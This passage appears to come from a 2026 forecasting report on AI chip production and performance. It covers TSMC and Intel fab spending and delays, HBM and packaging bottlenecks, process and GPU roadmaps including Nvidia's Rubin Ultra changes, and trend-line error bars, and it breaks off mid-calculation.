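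In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global, so the midpoint of the new range was 16% above their forecast. Observers still had plenty of warning, because TSMC's 2026 spending mostly adds output in 2028 and 2029. In October TSMC said it was too early to give a 2027 budget. 张 reports that analysts' average forecast for 2027 was $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

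About 70–80% of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes, 10% for specialty processes, and 10–20% for packaging, testing, masks and other items. In October Wei said TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction. He also said it would build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, counting packaging plants as well as fabs. According to TechNode, five N2 fabs were due to begin ramping up production in 2026. TSMC expects the annual capacity of N2 and its variants to more than double in 2027. This capacity forecast is the most useful of these statements to a forecaster because it gives a process, a date and a change in output.

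The $265 billion figure for Arizona is much less useful. In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion there, and its current projects include six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to the plan. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counted four more plants, for a total of 12, while Wei said "probably" four or more. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) put the number of fabs anywhere from six to more than ten. Wei told an analyst that there was no firm schedule and that progress would depend on the market. The total suggests how large the site could become, but a forecaster can't assign it to particular years.

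Spending also doesn't convert reliably into wafers. The first fab was originally planned to cost $12 billion and make 20,000 wafers a month, or $600,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. In 2022 TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on two fabs making more than 600,000 wafers a year between them, or 50,000 a month, which raises the figure to about $800,000. At that price, $265 billion would buy capacity for about 330,000 wafers a month. The real number will probably be much lower, because the money must also pay for packaging and research, and newer processes cost more per wafer.

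### How well announced dates have held

TSMC's first Arizona fab started production on its original schedule, although TSMC had said for more than a year that it would be late. In July 2023, TSMC moved the start of production from late 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers (Gordon 2023). Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage* adds that the shortage was of people to install equipment. In April 2024, TSMC still expected production to start in the first half of 2025. But the fab began volume production in late 2024, with yields similar to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix.

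The start date for TSMC's second Arizona fab has moved later and then earlier. In December 2022 TSMC planned to begin production there in 2026. The Japan Times (2024) reported in January 2024 that the date had slipped to 2027 or 2028, and by April TSMC was giving it as 2028. Demand for AI chips then surged, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that American customers urged the company to hurry. In January 2026 TSMC brought the date forward to the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed this to the third quarter. The planned process also changed. TSMC first announced 3-nanometre (N3) production, added 2-nanometre (N2) production in 2024, and now lists only N3 for the second fab and N2 for the third.

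Intel's plants have done much worse. Intel broke ground in Ohio in 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed the first fab there to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032, but kept the option to speed up if customers appeared. In July 2025 it cancelled a €30 billion site in Magdeburg, Germany, and a packaging and test plant near Wrocław, Poland, because too few customers had committed to buying. Tom's Hardware also lists a $25 billion expansion in Israel, on hold since mid-2024, and a $7 billion packaging and test complex in Penang, Malaysia, put on hold in early 2025 and later revived.

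| Plant | First announced start | Position in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | running since late 2024 | none |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | due in third quarter of 2027 | 6 to 21 months later |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | due in 2030 or 2031 | 5 to 6 years later |
| Intel Magdeburg, two fabs | – | cancelled | will not open |
| Intel Kiryat Gat, Israel | – | on hold | unknown |
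| Intel Wrocław, packaging and test | – | cancelled | will not open |
| Intel Penang, packaging and test | – | nearly complete, opening due late 2026 | unknown |

These cases are too few for a reliable average, and troubled plants attract more press coverage than punctual ones. For example, TSMC said in October 2026 that its new N3 fab in Tainan was on schedule for the first half of 2027. Among the three plants in the table with both an original and a current date, the median delay is about a year. A plant with customers waiting will probably start between zero and two years late, most likely about one. Plants built in the hope of finding customers are often enough cancelled or long delayed that an estimated probability of opening is more useful than a date.

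Demand seems to explain the difference between the two companies better than engineering does. Weak demand delayed Intel's sites, and strong demand sped up TSMC's second fab. Demand can also change faster than a company can build a plant. In April 2026, nine months after cancelling its Magdeburg plant, Intel reported "unprecedented demand for silicon" and was running short of capacity.

Location also affects how long a fab takes to build. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking to production for TSMC's first Arizona fab, compared with about two years for a typical fab in Taiwan. The Arizona figure seems too high. Construction began in April 2021 and production in late 2024, about three and a half years later, and even the announcement in May 2020 came only four and a half years before production. Building in Arizona has clearly taken longer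 than in Taiwan, but probably less than twice as long. This was also TSMC's first advanced fab in the United States, so later ones may go faster.

### When more wafers don't mean more AI chips

A plant's process can change after it opens. TSMC's conversion of N5 tools to N3 adds N3 wafers but removes N5 wafers, and TSMC can also shift some work among N7, N5 and N3. A company's past habits are also an unreliable guide. TrendForce reported that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but made an exception for N3 because of strong AI demand. A forecaster who relied on the usual pattern would have missed new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

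A finished plant may also run below capacity. Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on 18A, or roughly 40,000 a month. But Intel is limiting production and leaving part of the plant idle until yields reach normal levels, which it doesn't expect before early 2027. A plant's size can also be uncertain. Tom's Hardware describes Fab 52 as larger than TSMC's first two Arizona fabs combined, but TSMC's 2022 plan for those two came to 50,000 wafers a month, which is more than Fab 52's roughly 40,000.

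Other parts of the chip can be scarcer than wafers. The number of finished AI chips is the smallest of three quantities:

- good dies ÷ dies per chip
- the number of chips that the packaging plants can assemble
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

If each chip used eight HBM stacks, as Nvidia's B200 does, the plant in the earlier example would need 2.3 million stacks a month to produce 290,000 chips. If memory makers could supply only 1.5 million, output would fall to about 190,000 finished chips a month, and a second fab of the same size would not increase it.

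Two chips with similar dies can need very different amounts of memory and packaging, so a count of chips can't show which input is running out. Epoch AI therefore tracks advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM separately. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much of each input's supply went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI records each input in the quarter when manufacturers used it, because the finished chip may not be sold until later. Otherwise a shortage in one quarter could appear in the data for the next.

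Opinions have differed about which limit is tightest, and the answer may have changed over time. Epoch AI thought HBM might be the main constraint in late 2025. In January 2026 TSMC's managers said the main constraint on AI was the supply of TSMC's own wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary and transcript of its earnings call. They thought electricity was less of a problem because the large cloud companies had begun planning their supply five or six years earlier. By July Wei said packaging was limiting customers' growth.

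TSMC is expanding its packaging plants quickly. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields around Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging centers. When an analyst asked about EMIB-T, a competing packaging method from Intel, Wei said he hoped it would succeed, because it would take over some of TSMC's packaging work and let TSMC sell more wafers. Intel's packaging plants could then affect how many chips with TSMC dies reach the market, and an observer who followed only TSMC's plants would miss that effect.

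Memory was also scarce in 2026. Wei joked in July that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 67.7%, and he said rising component prices were hurting makers of consumer devices. Such a high margin suggests buyers were competing hard for memory. The difference in margins doesn't prove that memory was scarcer than wafers, because Wei also said TSMC avoids sudden price increases to keep its customers healthy.

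### Where outsiders see least

Estimates of chip output are best where companies publish their revenue. Epoch AI can estimate the number of chips Nvidia sold from its revenue, so the range for the H100 and H200 in the third quarter of 2024 extends only about 17% either side of the central estimate. Amazon makes chips for its own data centers, so there is less sales data. Epoch AI labels its figure for Amazon's older Trainium and Inferentia chips "more speculative" and gives no range.

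The uncertainty is greater for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that it made 12,500 Ascend 910C chips in the same quarter, with a range from 6,250 to 25,000. Epoch AI warns against taking even that range too literally, because it has no revenue model for Huawei. It also gives the same estimates for each of the first three quarters of 2024. Real production is unlikely to have been so steady, so an observer can't tell from these figures whether output was rising or falling.

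China's plants are easier to see than their output of AI chips. SEMI covers SMIC, the foundry that makes advanced chips for Huawei. It expects China to have the largest chipmaking capacity and the largest equipment spending of any country in 2026, but most of that capacity makes ordinary chips. To estimate AI chips, an outsider also needs to know how many advanced wafers go to Huawei, how many dies work, and how much HBM is available. Yield alone can greatly change the estimate. In the earlier example, doubling the flaw rate more than halved the plant's output without changing how the building looked from outside.

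## How far do published roadmaps fix the performance of the next chips?

Published roadmaps give a good deal of information about the next manufacturing processes and much less about the next AI chips. TSMC has stated, to within a few percentage points, how much faster and denser its 2028 process will be. But Nvidia reportedly halved the number of dies in a 2027 chip about a year before launch. The process improvements on TSMC's roadmap would supply only about a quarter of the usual gain in speed per chip.

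### What the foundries have promised

Foundries describe a new process with three numbers: how much faster a circuit runs at the same power, how much less power it needs at the same speed, and how many more transistors fit in the same area. The speed and power gains are alternatives, because engineers can raise the voltage to run faster or lower it to save energy, so a forecaster who multiplies them together counts one improvement twice.

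| Process | Volume production | Stated gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | end of 2025 | 10–15% faster or up to 30% less power; over 15% denser | N3E |
| TSMC A16 | planned for second half of 2026 | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power; up to 10% denser | N2P |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power; close to 20% denser | N2 |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | over 6% less area | A14 |
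| TSMC A12 | 2029 | power wiring on the back of the wafer | A14 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | up to 15% more performance per watt; about 30% denser | Intel 3 |
| Intel 14A | risk production planned for 2027 | 15–20% more performance per watt; about 30% denser | 18A |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | 12% faster or 25% less power; 5% less area | SF3 |
| Samsung SF1.4 | 2029, moved from 2027 | – | – |

TSMC gave the figures for A14 and its variants in July 2026. The Intel and Samsung rows are based on what those companies announced between 2023 and 2025, and their plans may have changed since. Each company compares a process with its own earlier one, so the percentages can't show whose process is best.

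The variants improve on their parent processes in different ways. A13 shrinks A14's patterns to 97% of their length and width, so they take up about 94% of the area (0.97 × 0.97). A16 and A12 move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which TSMC calls Super Power Rail. This leaves the front free for signal wiring and delivers current to the transistors through shorter, thicker wires. Large AI chips benefit most because they draw so much current.

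TSMC's numbers are fairly trustworthy because its customers run their own test chips years before launch and would soon notice an exaggerated claim. TSMC also promises small improvements, which a foundry is less likely to miss than ambitious ones. A14, for example, should fit about a fifth more transistors into the same area after roughly three years of progress.

### Intel's 10-nanometre process

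Intel missed an ambitious roadmap for its 10-nanometre process. For decades it had introduced a new process about every two years, and it planned to sell its first 10-nanometre products in 2016. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, told investors that they would come in the second half of 2017. In 2018 Intel was selling only one 10-nanometre chip, a small laptop processor with its built-in graphics switched off, and Krzanich delayed volume production to 2019. Laptop chips arrived in quantity that year, about three years late, and the first mainstream server chips followed in April 2021.

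Intel had tried to change too much at once. It aimed for about 101 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 37 million in its 14-nanometre process. That was a 2.7-fold increase, when a doubling was more usual. EUV machines weren't ready, so Intel used older light sources to build up the finest patterns in four or more steps, each of which could introduce errors. It also switched some of the thinnest wires to cobalt and placed electrical contacts directly above the transistors' gates. Each change would have been manageable alone, but together they made it hard to find out why dies were failing.

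Intel publicly admitted the first delay only about a year before the products were due, then missed its revised dates too. Anyone who relied on the latest official date would have wrongly expected the products in 2016, then 2017, then 2018.

The delay mattered less for the industry than for Intel. TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre process, which was about as dense as Intel's delayed one, in 2018. Chips of that density therefore reached the market about two years later than Intel's plan implied, and TSMC's customers didn't have to wait for Intel. A similar failure at TSMC would do more damage today, because nearly all AI chips come from its fabs and designers need years to move to another foundry.

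### The AI chips due by 2028

Nvidia's public roadmap lists a new generation or a major upgrade every year up to 2028. Among chips sold to outside buyers, AMD's are the nearest rivals to Nvidia's.

| Chip | Planned launch | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | two dies, 288 GB of HBM4 memory |
| AMD MI455X | second half of 2026 | computing dies on N2, 432 GB of HBM4 |
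| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | four dies in the original plan, reportedly now two |
| AMD MI500 | second half of 2027 | four dies, HBM4E memory |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | systems spanning several racks |

Google's closest competitor to Rubin Ultra is the TPU 8i, which it designed for running models rather than training them. SemiAnalysis thinks the TPU 8i and AMD's MI500 series could challenge Rubin Ultra in the number of chips that can work together, according to the Miami Herald.

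Rubin is the most recent test of this roadmap, and it shipped on schedule. In its results for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia said it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines 72 Rubin chips with Nvidia's own Vera processors. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Vera Rubin's sales in its first quarter at $20 billion, or 19% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Sales could grow this fast partly because Rubin uses a version of N3, for which TSMC already had large plants.

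The largest cloud companies also put the new racks to work in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

Nvidia's early performance figures for Rubin were partly right. In March 2025, about eighteen months before shipment, Nvidia promised 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for running models, and the finished chip has that rating. It also promised memory that would deliver 13 terabytes a second, but by January 2026 it had raised that figure to 22, an increase by a factor of 1.7. The memory figure matters more for work in which the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

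Knowing which manufacturing process two chips use isn't enough to predict which will be faster. The computing dies in AMD's MI455X use N2, a full generation newer than the N3 process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Yet AMD advertises 40 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, while Nvidia quotes 35 quadrillion for training and 50 quadrillion for running models. Nvidia's higher figure relies on hardware that compresses data as it goes.

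### Where a chip's gain comes from

A new AI chip can improve on the last one in at least seven ways. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long before launch an outsider can learn of each change.

| Source of gain | How it adds speed | Usual public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | more circuits per square millimetre | three years or more, from foundry roadmaps |
| Energy per operation | more work within a power limit | three years or more for the process, little for the circuit design |
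| Silicon area and number of dies | more circuits in each package | one to two years, from product roadmaps |
| Number format | more numbers through the same wires | months to two years |
| Memory bandwidth | less waiting for data | one to two years, from memory standards and product roadmaps |
| Architecture | more transistors doing useful arithmetic | often none before the designer's announcement |
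| Size of the linked system | less waiting for other chips | one to two years, from product roadmaps |

Comparing Rubin with its predecessor, Blackwell, separates some of these. The speeds below are Nvidia's specifications for its 72-chip racks divided by 72, and they exclude the speedup from sparsity.

| Per chip | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |
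| 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 quadrillion | 4 quadrillion | 1.6 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 5 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion | 3.5 |
| 4-bit operations per second, training | 10 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 22 terabytes per second | 2.8 |

Both chips use two dies of about the largest size a lithography machine can print, so the extra transistors come almost entirely from the denser process. At 16 bits Rubin's speed rose by a factor of 1.6, the same as its transistor count. At 8 and 4 bits it rose by a factor of 3.5, because Nvidia devoted a larger part of the chip to arithmetic on short numbers. TSMC's roadmap would have helped an observer foresee the factor of 1.6, but the rest of the increase at 8 and 4 bits came from Nvidia's design choice.

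The memory gain came from yet another industry. HBM4 doubles the number of data wires to each memory stack, and memory makers also run each wire faster. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, reports that Micron's version delivers up to 2.8 terabytes a second per stack, and Rubin has eight stacks. The industry published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, about a year and a half before Rubin shipped, so outsiders could expect a large improvement but could not predict its exact size.

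Rubin also draws more power than Blackwell. Mujtaba gives 1,800 and 2,300 watts for Rubin's two planned versions, against about 1,200 watts for Blackwell in the same kind of rack. Higher power lets a designer run more circuits at once, as long as data centers can supply the electricity and remove the heat.

#### What A14 would add

TSMC's figures for A14 can be used to estimate how much of a typical gain comes from the process. A circuit that needs 25% to 30% less power at the same speed does 1.33 to 1.43 times the work per watt (1 ÷ 0.75 to 1 ÷ 0.70). A14 follows N2 by about three years. Epoch AI finds that performance per AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, or 1.6³ = 4.1 times over three years.

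Improvements multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

log 1.33 ÷ log 4.1 = 20%

log 1.43 ÷ log 4.1 = 25%

Put differently, it would take four or five improvements the size of A14's, multiplied together, to match three years of growth in AI chips.

This calculation compares A14's gain per watt with Epoch AI's trend per chip. On a die of fixed size, 20% more transistors running 10 to 15% faster do 1.32 to 1.38 times as much work, which is 20 to 23% of the trend, though the die would draw about a fifth more power. The mismatch therefore has little effect on the estimate for speed per chip.

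The manufacturing process matters more for efficiency. Epoch AI says leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures don't quite agree, since doubling in 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Using them as upper and lower limits, work per watt would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 over three years, and A14's saving would account for roughly 30 to 45% of that gain. The remaining growth in speed per chip, a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, would have to come from chips that draw more power.

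There are two further reasons for caution. The trend comes from years when new processes often brought bigger improvements than A14 will, so they probably contributed more than 20 to 25% in the past. AI chips also don't move to a new process as soon as it is ready. N3 entered production in late 2022, almost four years before Rubin shipped on a later version of it. So A14's benefits may not reach most AI chips until 2029 or later.

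Complete systems can improve even more than chips. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a Vera Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Grace Blackwell rack. (A token is a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes.) TSMC originally promised that N3 would use 25 to 30% less power than N5, the process family used for Blackwell. That saving accounts for a factor of at most 1.43, or 15% of the tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale. The tenfold figure is the seller's own and surely depends on the model and on how fast each user expects an answer. Even if the true gain were fivefold, the process would account for less than a quarter of it on the same scale.

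Most of the performance gain in an AI chip comes from decisions that designers make after the foundry has chosen its process, and reveal even later. A foundry commits to a process five or more years ahead. A chip designer can settle the number formats and circuit layout two or three years before launch, change the packaging a year before, and keep improving the software after the chip is on sale.

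### Fewer bits per number

Lower-precision number formats have been one of the largest sources of these design gains. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Blackwell fits this exactly, performing 2.5, 5 and 10 quadrillion operations a second at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with makes it about twice as fast overall. Wires and memory carry a fixed number of bits per second, so they deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The circuits that multiply the numbers shrink by more than half, since multiplying two 8-digit binary numbers by the school method takes 64 one-digit products, while multiplying two 4-digit numbers takes only 16. But the circuits that add up the products don't shrink as much, because the running total needs more digits to keep thousands of roundings from ruining the result.

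Rubin departs from the rule between 16 and 8 bits, where its speed rises 4.4-fold. This is because Nvidia added many more 8-bit and 4-bit circuits than 16-bit ones, not because shorter numbers became more efficient. Nvidia presumably expects customers to use the shorter formats more. A headline speed can therefore jump because the designer prioritizes a different format, and a developer who still needs 16 bits gets only the 1.6-fold gain.

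Halving the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, made chips about eight times faster. Over the roughly nine years up to Blackwell, that averaged about a quarter more speed every year. This can't continue for long, because 4 bits have only 16 possible patterns. Nvidia's format uses them for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a useful range, the chip multiplies every group of 16 numbers by a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number.

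A 2-bit format would have only four bit patterns. With the shared scale factor, each number would take 2.5 bits, so moving from 4 bits to 2 would cut memory use 1.8-fold instead of twofold, and smaller groups with more scale factors would reduce the saving further. Researchers at Microsoft have trained language models whose stored weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so 4 bits isn't an absolute limit. But they kept 8 bits for the numbers that pass through the network, so much of the chip's data traffic didn't shrink. Developers who still train at 8 bits can gain one more doubling by moving to 4, but after that designers will have to find gains from something other than lower precision.

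### How Nvidia's plan for Rubin Ultra changed

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025 as a package of four large dies, twice as many as in Rubin. A year later, at its GTC conference, it showed Kyber, the rack that would hold the chip. Lockwood describes the rack on display as having 36 sliding trays with four GPU sockets each, or 144 chips in all. The current rack, Oberon, holds 72.

The number of chips in a rack matters because the largest AI models must be split across many chips, which constantly exchange partial results. Links inside a rack are much faster than the network between racks, so a bigger rack lets more chips share a model over fast links. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company also announced larger systems that span several racks, including NVL576 for Rubin Ultra and NVL1152 for Feynman. These names can be confusing because Nvidia has changed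 what the number counts. In 2025 it counted dies, so it also used the name NVL576 for a single Kyber rack with 144 four-die chips. It now counts packages, so the same rack is called NVL144.

In June 2026 the trade press reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die chip. Schilling (2026), in *Probleme beim Packaging*, attributed this to packaging problems. Mujtaba, citing an analyst and several social media accounts, named low yields and warpage. The materials in a package expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package bends, which can break the tiny connections underneath. Mujtaba also reported that memory makers had trouble with 16-layer stacks and that Nvidia went down to 12 layers, which cut the planned memory from 1 terabyte to 768 gigabytes.

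Mujtaba expected Nvidia to keep the promised performance by mounting two-die chips in pairs, side by side on the circuit board. Each pair would have as many dies as the chip originally planned but would take up two sockets, so a rack with 144 sockets would still hold half as much silicon as planned. He also noticed that the chips on display in March looked squarer than those in the original drawings, as two-die chips would. If he was right, Nvidia was already preparing the change three months before the reports.

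On 5 July SemiAnalysis wrote that Kyber itself had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) gives the fullest account. The cause was the midplane, a circuit board that carries every link between the chips in the rack and replaces more than 20,000 separate cables. According to trade analyses, it measures almost a square metre and has 78 layers of wiring, which manufacturers make as three stacks of 26 and press together. Some of the wires are no more than 25 thousandths of a millimetre apart, and the signals degrade if the wires' electrical properties vary by more than 5%.

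Nvidia's fallback was to bolt two Oberon racks together back to back. Cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, and Nvidia dropped it. Optical links could also join several racks, but SemiAnalysis didn't expect a version ready for full production before Feynman.

Together the reported changes reduce the largest group of dies that Nvidia can link at full speed in 2027:

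- Kyber as planned: 144 chips × 4 dies = 576 dies
- Kyber with the smaller chip: 144 × 2 = 288 dies
- Oberon with the smaller chip: 72 × 2 = 144 dies

That is a fourfold reduction in about two weeks of news, and it had nothing to do with transistors.

Nvidia disputed the reports without giving details. On 6 July it told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact", and didn't answer when asked whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treats this as a denial that Kyber was late. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, also denied that Nvidia had postponed the Rubin Ultra chips, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'nın çeyrek gelirinde rekor*. But *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that he didn't address the rack when he promised large deliveries of Vera Rubin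 in mid-July.

Most of this is consistent if the chip arrives in 2027 and the rack in 2028. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) similarly reports that suppliers in Taiwan said a late rack was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap.

In November 2026, after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the roadmap was on track. Kerravala reports that it still lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Those dates don't show when Kyber will arrive, because Rubin Ultra can also go into Oberon racks.

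Tom's Hardware, The Next Web and others were all relaying SemiAnalysis when they reported the rack's delay, so the evidence is narrower than the amount of coverage suggests. Rumours about Nvidia's hardware can also be exaggerated. The reports that Mujtaba collected in June included memory and heat-spreader problems with the ordinary Rubin chip, which went on to have the fastest sales ramp in Nvidia's history. Still, SemiAnalysis gave a specific engineering reason for the delay, and Nvidia answered with a general statement. As of December 2026, Rubin Ultra will most likely ship in 2027 with two dies, mostly in racks of 72, with Kyber following in 2028.

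A chip with two dies instead of four is half as fast, which would show up as a setback in a trend line of the fastest chips. The change should have little effect on the total computing power that Nvidia sells, because the same number of good dies would go into twice as many packages. Developers who need hundreds of dies working closely together would lose the most.

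## How well do trend lines predict chips, and when do physical limits end them?

A trend line usually predicts a measure of chip performance to within a factor of two over three years, but over ten years it is typically off by a factor of three. Physical limits won't end every trend at once. Clock speeds stalled around 2004 and the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2011, while computing power per chip kept rising.

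Extending a trend is the main alternative to tracking plants. A forecaster plots past performance against time on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line and reads off the value for a later year. The line is straight because chips tend to improve by a similar percentage each year. The method requires no knowledge of the plants. It also allows for design improvements that outsiders can't foresee, because earlier surprises of that kind are already part of the trend. But the line doesn't show what causes the improvement, so a forecaster can't tell from it when those causes will run out.

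### Current growth rates

Epoch AI also reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 49% a year since 2023. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), a group at MIT, found faster growth in speed per chip than Epoch AI's 1.6-fold a year. For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, they collected data on 102 Nvidia chips and traced the fastest one of each year. In the table, the figures for Nvidia's fastest chips are theirs and the rest are Epoch AI's.

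| Measure | Chips covered | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | AI chips since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 16-bit speed, before the extra gain from Tensor Cores | AI chips | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit speed, including Tensor Cores | Nvidia's fastest, 2007–2025 | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Performance per dollar | AI chips since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar | AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
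| Speed per watt | leading AI chips | 40% | 2 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt | Nvidia's fastest, 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Memory bandwidth | Nvidia's fastest, 2007–2025 | 30% | 2.7 years |

The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. Over five years, chips become 4.7 times as fast at 36% growth a year and 14 times as fast at 69%.

Most of that gap comes from Tensor Cores and shorter numbers. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speed for the earlier years. Adding 16-bit circuits and then Tensor Cores raised the line about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold jump amounts to a factor of 1.14 a year, and without it annual growth would be nearer 48% than 69%. The MIT group argues that studies which leave out Tensor Cores understate progress. That is right for past progress, since developers did get the extra speed,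 but the jump is a problem for extending the line into the future, because chipmakers can introduce Tensor Cores only once.

Recent chips support a middling growth rate. Rubin does four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 did four years earlier, a gain of 42% a year, and it uses two large dies instead of the H100's one. For 8-bit arithmetic, the gain is 8.8-fold, or 72% a year.

The 49% figure for performance per dollar is also less steady than it looks, because it mostly reflects one change of chip generation. Epoch AI fitted it to twelve quarters of sales and gives a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024.

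#### Two figures for energy efficiency

Epoch AI's energy-efficiency figures, 40% growth a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, don't match, probably because they come from two different Epoch AI studies. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the 40% with a doubling time of two years, which is consistent (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). The 2.7 years comes from *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), where it is the doubling time for general GPUs. For the chips that AI developers used, the 2023 study found a doubling time of 3.0 years, or 26% growth a year, measured on 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores.

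Individual chips fall in between. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. The comparison of the H100 with Rubin depends on the number format. At 16 bits, Rubin does only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much computation per watt, or 5% to 12% more a year, depending on which of its two reported power levels applies. At 8 bits, it does 2.7 to 3.4 times as much, or 28% to 36% more a year. The 16-bit figure may slightly understate Rubin's efficiency, because the chip probably doesn't draw full power when most of its low-precision circuits are idle.

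TSMC's promised power saving for A14 works out to 10% to 13% a year, so most of the 40% has probably come from shorter number formats and better circuits. Because those formats are already down to 4 bits, the 40% rate looks hard to sustain into the 2030s.

### Putting error bars on a trend

A useful trend forecast needs a range as well as a central value. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide that range should be and tested the answer on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

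log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. The shocks have mean zero and standard deviation K.

In a random walk, shocks have permanent effects. If a new process arrives a year late, a forecaster who fits an ordinary trend line expects the industry to catch up soon. In a random walk, progress resumes at its usual pace but remains a year behind the old trend.

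To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. If the drift is the average of m past yearly changes and the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That error is an average of m shocks, so its variance is K²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Beyond m years, the drift error contributes more than the new shocks.

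Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They pretended to stand at a past date, used only the six years of data before it, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with what happened. After 6,391 such forecasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. A correction with one extra parameter, θ, fits the errors well at nearly every horizon when θ is 0.63. The variance then becomes

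K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

#### A ten-year example

For transistors they had 38 years of costs, so m is 37. The drift was −0.50, which means the cost fell by 39% a year, and K was 0.24. Ten years at that drift gives a change of −5.0 in the logarithm, so the central forecast is that transistors become e^5 = 148 times cheaper. The error follows in four steps:

- τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7
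- the square bracket = 2.62 × 12.7 − 1.26 = 32.1
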